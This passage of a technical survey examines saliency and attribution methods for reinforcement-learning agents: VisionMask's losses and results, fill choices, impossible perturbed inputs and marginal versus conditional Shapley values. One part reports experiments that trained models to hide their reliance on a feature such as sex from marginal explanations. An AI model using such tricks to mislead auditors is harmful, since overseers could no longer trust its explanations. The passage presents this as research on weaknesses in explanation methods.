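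The *action loss* $L_a$ links each mask to its action. Let $a$ be the action that the agent chose on the full frame, and $z_{ij}$ the agent's logit for action $j$ when it sees $s_i$. Then

$$L_a = -\frac{1}{K}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}} + \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}\right].$$

The first logarithm requires the agent to prefer $a$ when given the part of the frame selected for $a$, which prevents masks that leave out something the action needs. With this term alone, the network could return the same mask for every action. The second logarithm prevents that by requiring $a$ to have a higher logit with its own mask than with any other action's mask. Zuo and colleagues added this contrast because the Explainer treats all the other classes as one group. That suits a good classifier, which gives absent classes probabilities near zero, but an agent's second choice may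 be almost as probable as its first.

However, minimising $L_a$ doesn't preserve how close a decision was. Suppose the agent jumps with probability 0.55. A mask that keeps this probability contributes $-\ln 0.55 = 0.60$ to the first part of the loss, before the division by $K$, while a mask that raises it to 0.95 contributes 0.05. Training therefore favours masks that make the agent look more certain than it was. SSINet avoids this by directly comparing the agent's outputs with and without the mask.

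The *negative entropy loss* applies to the rest of the frame. If $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ is the probability of action $j$ when the agent sees $\tilde{s}_i$, then

$$L_{ne} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde{p}_{ij}\log\tilde{p}_{ij},$$

which is lowest when all actions are equally probable. The loss prevents the mask from leaving out duplicate evidence. On the first section's road sign, a mask that keeps only the word "right" satisfies the action loss, but the remaining "10 miles" would still make the vehicle turn right every time. Only when the mask covers both entries does the rest of the sign leave the vehicle choosing at random.

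Without a limit on size, a mask could satisfy the other losses by keeping the whole frame. The *area loss* prevents this:

$$L_{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \big|\operatorname{mean}(m_i) - a_{max}\big|.$$

Zuo and colleagues recommend setting $a_{max}$ to 0.1, so an all-or-nothing mask would keep about a tenth of the frame. They intend this as an upper limit, and want masks for unchosen actions to be empty if necessary. But the formula as printed also penalises masks smaller than $a_{max}$.

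Training VisionMask requires passing gradients back through the agent, so it couldn't explain the Stockfish engine that Puri and colleagues studied. Once trained, though, VisionMask needs only the frame and the chosen action.

### Why a uniform output is the wrong target

The entropy loss suits classifiers better than agents. If a mask hides the only cat in a photograph, there may be nothing left to classify, so the classifier should be uncertain. But an agent always has to act, and it may have good reason to be certain about what to do in the remaining scene.

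An example from Zuo and colleagues shows the difficulty. Mario moves left to avoid a piranha plant, and VisionMask highlights the plant. When they remove it, the agent jumps right instead, which is sensible because these plants regularly withdraw into their pipes and leave the way clear. But if the agent is confident about jumping right, the entropy loss penalises the mask for hiding only the plant. To lower the loss, the mask network would also have to hide whatever prompts the jump, or leave visible a part of the image that happens to make the agent uncertain.

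For most agents, a uniform output doesn't accurately represent ignorance. In the conditional approach of Beechey and colleagues, an agent with no visible features falls back on its average behaviour, which would be far from uniform for a Mario agent that mostly runs right.

The published tests provide little evidence that this loss helps. When Zuo and colleagues added it to the action loss in Super Mario Bros., the share of actions that the masked frames reproduced fell from 96.7 to 96.5 per cent, and two other quality measures also barely changed. Most of the improvement came after they added the area loss.

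### Six environments and a user study

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on six agents. Five of the agents played Super Mario Bros., Enduro, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man and the three-dimensional shooter VizDoom, and the sixth drove in the simulator Highway. Three of the other methods came from image classification: LIME, which hides regions of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses; RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks; and the Explainer. The remaining two were Greydanus's method and SARFA.

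Accuracy here is the share of held-out states in which the agent takes the same action on the masked frame as on the original. The insertion score is the average probability of the chosen action as pixels are added to the fill, most important first, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better.

| Method | Mario: accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Highway: accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
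|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 77.8% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| RISE | 80.5% | 38.0% | 18.9% | 82.5% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 16.9% | 20.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% | 24.7% | 20.9% |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 21.4% | 55.6% | 97.6% | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Explainer | 92.2% | 49.0% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 24.4% | 20.4% |
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 67.6% | 20.4% | 98.1% | 25.8% | 19.8% |

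VisionMask had the best accuracy and insertion scores in all six environments and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros., where RISE did slightly better. Its accuracy was above 98 per cent in the three Atari games and 87.8 per cent in VizDoom.

VisionMask beats SARFA's accuracy by 79 percentage points in Super Mario Bros. but by only half a point in Highway. The Highway gap is about ten of the 1,993 test states, which is too little to show that one method is better. The insertion and deletion scores in Highway are also nearly the same for every method, and all are close to 20 per cent, the probability each of the agent's five actions would have under a uniform choice. This is probably because the agent outputs Q-values. When they are close together, a softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities, even if the agent always picks the same action. The pattern is similar in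 VizDoom, where a uniform choice among seven actions would give each about 14.3 per cent, and VisionMask scores 14.2 for deletion and 18.1 for insertion.

High accuracy doesn't require a selective map either. RISE reached 80.5 per cent in Super Mario Bros. although its maps gave nearly every pixel a similar score, and a map that kept the whole frame would reach 100 per cent. The comparison also favours VisionMask, because it is trained to reproduce the action from a masked frame, while the maps of Greydanus and colleagues and of SARFA were not designed to be used as masks. So the accuracy figures mainly show that VisionMask achieves its training goal on new frames. That is still useful to know, because the network has to find a suitable mask for an unfamiliar frame in a single pass.

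Zuo and colleagues then showed 63 people nine game states with the agent's action and VisionMask's saliency map. More than 89 per cent found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. According to the appendix, participants answered yes or no to whether the map's explanation matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. They could therefore answer "yes" when a map highlighted what a human player would look at, even if the agent relied on something else. The study had no comparison group with different maps and, unlike the study by Iyer and colleagues, didn't ask participants to predict the agent's next action.

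### The fill behind the mask

The 2024 preprint of VisionMask claims to produce explanations "without perturbation or altering the agent". The method does leave the agent unaltered, but its overlay formula clearly perturbs the input, and it replaces far more of the frame than Greydanus's small blurred patches do. The analyst also still has to choose the fill, because VisionMask learns only where to put it.

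Zuo and colleagues tested four fills in Super Mario Bros.:

| Reference value | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5% | 20.4% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9% | 25.0% |
| Mean colour | 97.6% | 54.5% | 18.2% |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7% | 16.8% |

They chose the background as the best balance. It scored best on insertion, which fits the idea that an agent behaves more normally when the fill resembles something the game draws. But black and the mean colour did better on deletion. A strange fill may lower the deletion score partly by disrupting the agent, regardless of what it covers, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better map.

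The results also seem to vary between training runs. In a separate test of area limits, the recommended setting of 0.1 had an insertion score of 57.0, compared with 67.6 in the main results. Zuo and colleagues don't explain this gap, which is as large as the difference between the background and blur fills.

The choice of fill also complicates the comparison with the Explainer. Stalder and colleagues designed the Explainer with black fill. On insertion in Super Mario Bros., it scored 49.0, while VisionMask with black fill scored 51.7. Much of VisionMask's large lead over the Explainer may therefore come from the background fill rather than the contrast between actions. Testing VisionMask without that contrast would have helped to settle the question, but Zuo and colleagues didn't do this.

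### When a background fill gives a possible state

Zuo and colleagues defined the background differently across environments. For Super Mario Bros. and Enduro, they took the background colour from each frame. For Seaquest, they used one picture of an empty sea with the background of the oxygen gauge. They used a constant blue for Ms. Pac-Man, the simulator's default grey for Highway and plain black for VizDoom.

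A fill of this kind can produce a possible state if it removes one whole object and leaves exactly what the game would have drawn behind it. The rules must also allow the object to be absent. Zuo and colleagues give examples in which they removed highlighted regions and recorded the agent's new action. Some of the edited scenes could occur in play and others could not:

| Region removed | Change in the agent's action | Could play produce the scene? |
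|---|---|---|
| A shark in Seaquest | Stops firing and moves down and right | Yes, sharks come and go |
| Half of the full oxygen bar in Seaquest | Stays at the surface instead of diving | Yes, while the tank refills |
| An oncoming car in Enduro | Accelerates as it moves left | Yes, the road is often clear |
| A Goomba (a walking enemy) in Super Mario Bros. | Jumps on the spot, not to the right | Yes, after Mario has killed it |
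| The top of a pipe in Super Mario Bros. | Jumps on the spot, not to the right | No, the level's layout is fixed |
| Most of the track in Enduro | Steers left instead of right | No, the game always draws the road |

Even the possible scenes require a clean edit in every frame of the agent's stack. VisionMask's mask has one value for each screen position, so if the same mask applies to all four frames, it must also cover a moving shark's earlier positions.

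The score display and the player's character are harder cases, because the game draws them throughout normal play. A background fill can erase either one cleanly, but the resulting frame has no score or no player. VisionMask often highlights Mario or the submarine, so the frame that keeps only what is outside the highlighted region may have no player in it.

The clean removals are good evidence about individual decisions. The shark example supports the claim that the agent fires because of the shark, and an analyst could get nearly the same input by deleting the shark in a simulator. But Zuo and colleagues show only selected examples and don't report how often removing a highlighted object changes the action.

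Training also involves much more drastic edits than these. With an area limit of 0.1, the version of the frame that has to reproduce the action is mostly fill. Mario and an enemy might appear in an empty sky with no ground beneath them. Masks can also have intermediate values, so an object with a mask value of 0.3 looks faint and transparent against the background.

A better picture of the background wouldn't solve the problem of impossible inputs in general. Zuo and colleagues suggest that similar techniques could work for features other than pixels. But if a mask kept the cosine of the pendulum's angle and took the sine from another possible state, the two values usually wouldn't correspond to any angle.

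### Joint effects and impossible inputs

Of the first section's three complaints about perturbation, VisionMask best addresses the one that highlighted features fail to reproduce the action, because it is trained to select features that do. It also accounts for features that act jointly. In the braking example, the action loss penalizes a mask that keeps only sensor A, so the network has to keep B or C as well.

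The problem of impossible inputs remains, and learning the mask may make it worse. Greydanus's method places its blurred patches on a fixed grid, whatever the agent does, but a mask network uses the agent's gradients to search for the arrangement of pixels and fill that produces the desired output. If the agent responds oddly to some impossible arrangement, the search can find and exploit it. The agent then takes the right action on the masked frame for a reason that played no part in the original decision.

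Stalder and colleagues explain in their supplement that they left out the classification scores for masked images because the classifier had never learned to handle heavy masking. It gave relatively high scores to every class when shown a completely black image. They also warn that a black background can act as adversarial information, meaning input that misleads a network.

A single network has to produce the learned masks for thousands of different frames, which makes it harder to rely on a trick that works for only one. The masks also tend to follow the outlines of recognisable objects, and removing those objects often changes the agent's action in ways that make sense. These are reasonable grounds for using the masks to decide what to test next, but they don't rule out a trick that works across many frames, such as using the agent's habitual response to an enemy on an otherwise empty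 screen.

Another option is to train the network on masked inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Stalder and colleagues suggest retraining a classifier on both original and masked images. Shi and colleagues trained new agents that saw only the pixels selected by a saliency method. In Enduro, these agents averaged 2,755 points with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with Greydanus's maps and 820 with a gradient method. This is good evidence that SSINet's masks preserve the information needed to play, but the new agents may use that information differently from the original agent.

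Some researchers now build masks into an agent's training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of a value function, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, and uses the resulting masks to guide how the agent learns to represent its visual input. The method is designed to help agents generalise to new tasks, so it can't explain an already trained agent.

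## How far impossible inputs distort the scores

Impossible inputs distort the scores from mask networks and other perturbation methods only if the agent responds oddly to those inputs. If the agent responds to (0, 0.8) much as it does to the real angles nearby, running it on that input does little harm. But nothing guarantees this, and a short calculation on the pendulum shows that the scores can take almost any value.

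### Two controllers that agree at every angle

Leave out the angular velocity, and write $x$ for the cosine entry and $y$ for the sine entry. Two controllers compute the torque as

$$g(x,y) = y, \qquad h(x,y) = y + 5(x^2 + y^2 - 1).$$

The bracket is zero at every angle, so both controllers push equally hard in every state the pendulum can be in. The construction follows Frye and colleagues, who point out that if real inputs always obey a constraint, adding that constraint to the model leaves its outputs on real data unchanged.

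At 53 degrees the cosine is 0.6 and the sine is 0.8, and both controllers output 0.8. Setting the cosine to 0 leaves $g$ at 0.8, but $h$ falls to $0.8 + 5(0.64 - 1) = -1.0$, a change of 1.8. Setting the sine to 0 changes $g$ by 0.8 and $h$ by 4.0.

Shapley values with marginal replacement also separate the two controllers. Suppose that all angles are equally common, so that $x$ and $y$ average 0 and their squares average 0.5. For $h$, the characteristic function is then

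$$f(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad f(\{x\}) = 5(0.36 + 0.5 - 1) = -0.7,$$
$$f(\{y\}) = 0.8 + 5(0.5 + 0.64 - 1) = 1.5, \qquad f(\{x,y\}) = 0.8.$$

The cosine's value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.7 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 1.5) = -0.7$, and the sine's is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.7) = 1.5$. With conditional replacement, a cosine of 0.6 leaves two possible angles, whose torques of 0.8 and −0.8 average 0, while a sine of 0.8 fixes the torque at 0.8. Both controllers get the same values:

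| Score | Cosine in $g$ | Sine in $g$ | Cosine in $h$ | Sine in $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change when the entry is 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The factor of 5 in $h$ is arbitrary. With a factor of $k$, the cosine's marginal value is $-0.14k$ and the sine's is $0.8 + 0.14k$. If $k$ is −5, the cosine gets 0.7 and the sine 0.1, so the ranking reverses even though the controller still behaves exactly like $g$. Increasing $k$ can make the scores arbitrarily large. Action probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the error, but it can still cover most of that range.

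### Why smaller steps do not help

Replacing an entry with a slightly different value, instead of 0, still distorts the scores. Raising the cosine by 0.01 changes $h$ by about 0.06, and raising it by 0.001 changes $h$ by about 0.006. As the step shrinks, the ratio of the change in $h$ to the step approaches the slope of $h$, which is $10x = 6$, while the slope of $g$ in the same direction is 0. Gradient-based saliency uses these slopes, so it gives the two controllers different scores even though it evaluates both at a real state.

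Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, state that gradient saliency and LIME do not suffer from extrapolation, meaning they don't rely on a model's outputs far from its data. This is reasonable if features are only correlated, because a small change to a data point usually keeps it near others. But when an exact equation ties the features together, almost any change to one feature alone, however small, produces an impossible state.

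A simple policy doesn't prevent the distortion either. The controller $h$ is additive, meaning it is a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$, so the two features don't interact. An analyst who confirmed this and concluded that the features could safely be scored one at a time would still get 1.8 and 4.0.

Moving both entries together works, because the torque then changes at the same rate in both controllers as the rod turns, $\cos\theta$, or 0.6. For $h$, the cosine contributes $6 \times (-0.8) = -4.8$ to this rate and the sine contributes $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$. Both slopes are steep, but their contributions largely cancel in any movement the rod can make.

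### When the altered input is a real state

All the differences between $g$ and $h$ come from points off the circle. If the analyst changes the cosine from 0.6 to −0.6, the rod moves to another real angle, both controllers still output 0.8, and the cosine's score is 0 for both. More generally, two policies that agree in every state the agent can meet get the same scores if every altered input is one of those states. For a Shapley value, this has to hold for every combination of features in the sum. Changing only the pendulum's speed still gives a possible state, but the marginal Shapley value for speed also includes cases where the cosine and sine come from different moments.

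Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) base a method on this condition in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They evaluate the model only on the data manifold, the region where real data lie, and report that the resulting scores are robust to changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Even when every input is possible, scoring features one at a time can miss what caused an action. Suppose a vehicle brakes for a red light or a car ahead, and it currently sees both. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still enough to make the vehicle brake. Both features therefore score zero, although the vehicle would not have braked if both had been absent. All four combinations of light and car occur on real roads, so impossible inputs do not cause this failure.

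The remedy here is therefore different, and it is to average over combinations of features. If the analyst removes the light and the car together, the vehicle stops braking, and a Shapley calculation that starts from an empty road with a green light gives each feature 0.5. Averaging works in this case because the combinations are possible. For $h$, the same averaging with marginal replacement produced −0.7 and 1.5.

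### How different two networks can be

The controller $h$ is hypothetical, and a trained network might not resemble it. Training can correct a network's outputs only in states that occur, so the data don't favour $g$ over $h$. The network's behaviour in impossible states depends on its architecture, its starting weights and any tendency of the training method to produce smooth functions.

The altered input's distance from the nearest real state and the steepness of the policies together limit the possible distortion. Let $d$ be that distance, and suppose that neither policy's output changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. If the policies agree at that real state, their outputs at the altered input can differ by at most $2Ld$. The point (0, 0.8) lies 0.2 from the real state (0, 1), so two controllers as smooth as $g$, for which $L = 1$, could differ at (0, 0.8) by at most 0.4. The controller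 $h$ differs from $g$ by 1.8 because it is much steeper, changing by 2.0 between those two points.

How much the scores are distorted depends on how far the altered inputs are from real ones and how sharply the trained network's output changes over that distance. Most of the relevant experiments use ordinary prediction models rather than agents.

### Measurements on prediction models

Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, a form of marginal replacement that shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get. They generated data from a known formula, a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the first two of those were strongly correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 data points, and repeated the simulation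 50 times.

When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When the first two were correlated, the forests and neural networks ranked them above the three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly because the true formula was linear, so their extrapolations were correct.

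More data reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. In a variant where the two correlated features had a weight of 0.8, their average rank should have been 4, counting up from the least important. At the highest correlation, their average rank fell as the dataset grew to 5,000 points, but never went below 5.

A second experiment is closer to the comparison of $g$ and $h$. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data in which the target depended only on the first of two correlated features. Predictions differed between networks much more away from the training data than near it, so networks with the same training can respond quite differently to the inputs that shuffling creates. Random forests erred more systematically, with predictions that depended on the irrelevant feature away from the data and so made it look important.

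Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test and got a milder result for neural networks. Shuffling gave the two correlated features about the same importance as when they were independent. The true formula gives the same result, so these networks seem to have extrapolated well. Borgonovo and colleagues still count this as an error, because the importance should fall from 0.167 to 0.033 when the replacement values respect the correlation. But the lower figure measures only what each feature adds to what the other already reveals, so a gap between the two kinds of score is not enough to show that a model extrapolated badly.

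Their results on house prices in Boston include a much clearer failure. They compared three models on a dataset with 13 features and an average house value of 22.5:

| Model | Share of variance explained on test data | Effect of unrestricted shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with interactions | 0.92 | A zoning feature scores about 220, against 0.72 or 54 with restricted replacements |
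| Neural network | 0.85 | The score for highway access is about four times or three times the restricted one |
| Random forest | 0.80 | Scores change much less |

The regression was the most accurate model on real houses and the worst affected by impossible ones. For one house, which it valued at 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax feature a value of 448, and the calculation included a prediction of about −1,000. Something has clearly gone wrong there, even without a restricted target for comparison. The two restricted scores for the zoning feature, 0.72 and 54, differ so much that at least one of the replacement methods must have left much of the problem unsolved.

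Borgonovo and colleagues describe the impact of impossible inputs on the neural network and the forest as low. For the network, this is fair if an analyst only wants to know which features rank highest, since the methods broadly agree on that. But the scores can be several times too large, so the description understates the problem for an analyst who uses their size.

The forest did better partly because its predictions are averages of values from the training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range. The regression uses products of features, which have no such limit. Action probabilities are also bounded, but Q-values and raw torques usually aren't, so the worst distortions are more likely in scores based on Q-values or torques.

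Frye and colleagues showed that a neural network can be trained to behave like $h$. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. With marginal replacement, the average Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional values remained similar. Such training could therefore hide most of a network's reliance on sex from a marginal explanation without changing its predictions much.

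*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a similar experiment by Slack and colleagues, who manipulated Shapley explanations with a model that differed from the original only on inputs unlike real data. Both experiments prove that such models exist and are not hard to make. But the researchers built these models deliberately, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training produces one.

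Another of Frye and colleagues' tests did use ordinary training. They generated data with 20 features that normally all agreed, apart from noise, and made outliers by flipping the first five. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual data, identified every outlier. A correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the flipped features. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when there was very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement had a much lower error rate.

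The model seems to have worked correctly, although Frye and colleagues attribute these errors to uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. Mixing features from different data points creates new outliers, and the model identified them as outliers. The scores were wrong because the calculation used these unusual inputs. An agent's scores could be misleading for the same reason. If a missing paddle makes the agent behave as though the game has ended, that may be a sensible response to a strange screen, but it explains little about the previous move.

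### Measurements on agents

Researchers who work on agents, including Beechey et al., Qian et al., Wang et al. and Atrey et al., mostly give reasons to distrust impossible inputs without measuring how much they distort the scores. Two studies come closer to measuring this.

One of them, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested how much the results depend on the reference value. Its simplest method slides a square of one colour across the frame and records how much the chosen action's Q-value falls. The researchers then ran an insertion test like the one for VisionMask, but started from black or from random noise and tracked the Q-value instead of the action's probability. Higher scores are again better, and the last column gives the result for a random ordering of pixels.

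| Game and fill used in the test | Black squares | Grey squares | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, black | 3.08 | near random | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite, black | 5.65 | near random | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, black | 1.01 | near random | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |

In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, changing only the colour of the square changed a map's score from far better than chance to no better than chance, or the reverse. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the methods but found no method that worked in every version of the test. Results also varied widely between states, with standard deviations often as large as the averages. The choice of fill made a smaller difference in Zuo and colleagues' test of VisionMask.

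This is strong evidence that an agent's scores depend on the reference value, but weaker evidence that the agent behaves arbitrarily. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black square may erase an object, while a grey one adds something new to the screen. An agent could respond sensibly to both and still produce different attribution maps.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) compared agents that behave identically. They trained 100 networks, differing only in random seed, to copy an optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically throughout the task.

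Feature rankings varied across the 82 policies. Gross and colleagues list 21 policies that share a ranking with at least one other, and these 21 have nine different rankings among them. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 policies had its own ranking. The differences were modest, however. The same four features came first in all the listed policies, in varying order, and the rankings differed mostly in the less important features.

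These scores came from gradients, which describe the effect of fractional changes in the features, but the taxi's features can only be whole numbers. A flag called "done" also ranked first for every listed policy. If the flag marks the end of an episode, as its name suggests, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, so it can't explain why the taxi chose different actions in different situations.

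But impossible inputs may not explain all the disagreement. The policies chose the same actions, but possibly with different probabilities. If one network gave "north" a probability of 0.51 and another gave it 0.99, their scores could differ even if every altered input were a possible state.

Gross and colleagues also lengthened the task from five jobs to seven. Five policies that had all completed five jobs with certainty completed seven with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. The extra jobs led to states that were possible but outside the original task. The policies' agreement on the original task did not extend to these states, and there is even less reason to expect agreement on inputs that no task could produce.

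Neither study measured how far its altered inputs were from states the agents had visited, or compared scores from impossible inputs with scores from similar changes that led to real states. So there are few direct measurements on agents, and they don't establish how large the distortion usually is.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

The pendulum would be a good place to start, because its possible states are known exactly. A researcher could train one controller, then train 50 networks with different starting weights to copy its torque over a fine grid of possible angles and speeds. The researcher would then keep only the copies whose torque stays within 0.01 of the original's everywhere on the grid, and compute marginal and conditional Shapley values for each in the same states.

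If the conditional values use only averages over states from the grid, each average is within 0.01 of the original controller's. A feature's contribution is the difference between two such averages, so its Shapley value is within 0.02 of the original's. If the marginal values vary by much more than this, the extra variation must come from inputs outside the grid, which are almost all impossible. If they vary no more than the conditional values, networks of this kind behave more like $g$ than $h$, and impossible inputs matter much less than they could according to the calculation at the start.

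The copies might still share a fault, as Hooker and Mentch's random forests did, so close agreement would not prove that the scores are sound. Copies may also differ from agents that learned by trial and error, so the researcher could repeat the test on separately trained agents, keeping those that agree closely in both their actions and their action probabilities. In tasks with too many states for an exact calculation, Beechey and Şimşek's sampling method could supply the conditional values.

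For Atari agents, a researcher could remove the same object once by painting over its pixels and once by deleting it from the game's internal state and redrawing the frame. The difference between the two scores would directly measure the distortion for that object. The researcher could also measure how much each painted frame differs from the redrawn one, to test whether larger visual errors cause larger errors in the scores.

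## Which of several dependent features should get the credit

Even if experiments like these showed that trained networks respond sensibly to impossible inputs, marginal and conditional replacement would still often give different scores. Marginal replacement always gives zero credit to a feature that the network ignores but that is correlated with one it uses, while conditional replacement usually gives such a feature part of the credit. Better estimates can't settle which is right, because the two scores can differ even when both are exact.

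### The case for giving an unused feature zero

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. A model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs. With marginal replacement, fixing $x_2$ at 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5, so $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 0.5. With conditional replacement, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 implies that $x_1$ is also 1, so each input gets 0.25.

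Their argument for zero depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. An analyst who observes that $x_2$ is 1 also learns something about $x_1$, but setting the second input to 1 leaves the first input and the output unchanged. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that enter the algorithm. The true features may affect one another in complicated ways, but an analyst can overwrite a number without changing the object, just as a jammed sensor can change an agent's input without changing the world. The marginal formula gives exactly the average output after the number is overwritten, and it requires no causal diagram of the outside world.

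Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages in 2017 and used marginal replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Contrary to the usual account, Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the software by estimating the conditional average more closely. Practice is still divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, implements the marginal one.

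Their numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They calculated both kinds of value for linear models, some with random coefficients and some fitted to motion data from smartphones, and marginal values came closer to the correct attribution. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. That product equals the marginal Shapley value in any linear model, so the test was almost certain to favor marginal values.

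Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat a zero score for an unused feature as an axiom, which they call Dummy. They point out that Shapley's zero rule doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only a player who never changes the characteristic function. With conditional replacement, an unused feature can change that function by revealing the value of another feature. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional replacement still gave the other seven non-zero scores.

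Another of their examples shows how a conditional score can mislead someone who wants to know what a feature does. Let the output be $100x + y$, and let the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) be equally common. The conditional Shapley value of $y$ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 therefore lowers its score by about 24, even though it increases the output by 1. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$, so a low $y$ implies a high output. The score correctly measures the information $y$ provides, but it misrepresents the effect of raising $y$.

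Sundararajan and Najmi also object on practical grounds. When every value is unique, conditional replacement divides the credit equally, as with the pendulum's continuous features. They tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as equal, but the two thresholds gave different scores and they saw no clear way to choose between them. Their preferred method replaces missing features with values from a single baseline input, which they concede tends to create unrealistic inputs, such as pictures that mix black pixels with the original ones.

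### The case for following the information

Frye and colleagues reply that "the model does not use this feature" means less than it seems to. In their census experiment, they brought the marginal score for sex to zero with little change in the predictions. If the other features fully determine a person's sex, an engineer can do this without changing any predictions for real people, by replacing the entry for sex with a formula that computes it from the others. The new model never reads the entry, but it is exactly as biased as the old one and has the same conditional scores.

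Sundararajan and Najmi also appeal to fairness, but reach the opposite conclusion. If a lender's model ignores a feature, as a rule requires, a non-zero score for that feature could wrongly suggest that the lender broke the rule. Both arguments are sound because they concern different rules. One rule forbids a model from using a feature as an input, and the other forbids its decisions from varying with that feature, even indirectly through other features. An auditor has to know which rule applies before choosing a score.

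Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no survey answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers, and computed Shapley values from how much each answer improved accuracy. These agreed with the conditional values of the original forest, averaged over the data. So for a model that fits its data well, the conditional values show which features are most informative about the outcome. A critic could object that if an analyst can get the same values by training other models, the values describe the data at least as much as they describe the original forest.

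Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that a zero score for an unused feature may look desirable, but they doubt that it matters much in practice. Neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so features that a policy ignores completely are rare outside invented examples. This argument addresses the axiom only in its exact form, where a feature has no effect at all. If changing a feature never moves the policy's output by more than 0.01, its marginal Shapley value can't exceed 0.01 either, but its conditional value may be 0.25. An engineer would want to know about that difference even though the network uses the feature slightly.

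Their earlier objection, that responses to undefined states can't be interpreted, is a stronger reply. But they still allow marginal replacement in their framework and say the choice may depend on the user.

### The road sign with marginal replacement

The road-sign example shows where the two sides disagree. The vehicle meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", equally often, and follows the direction on each. Marginal replacement also depends on what the policy does at two signs that never occur. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy turns right at "right, 2 miles" and $q$ the probability that it turns right at "left, 10 miles".

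At the first junction, the characteristic function for turning right is

$$f(\emptyset) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad f(\{\text{direction}\}) = \frac{1+p}{2}, \qquad f(\{\text{distance}\}) = \frac{1+q}{2}, \qquad f(\{\text{both}\}) = 1.$$

If only the direction is known, half of the draws supply 10 miles, which gives the real sign, and half supply 2 miles, which gives a right turn with probability $p$. The calculation for the distance is the same with $q$. The Shapley values are then

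$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+p}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1+q}{2}\right) = \frac{1+p-q}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \frac{1-p+q}{4}.$$

They always add up to 0.5, which comes from the real signs. How the 0.5 divides depends entirely on $p$ and $q$, and so on signs the vehicle never meets. Here are five policies that drive identically:

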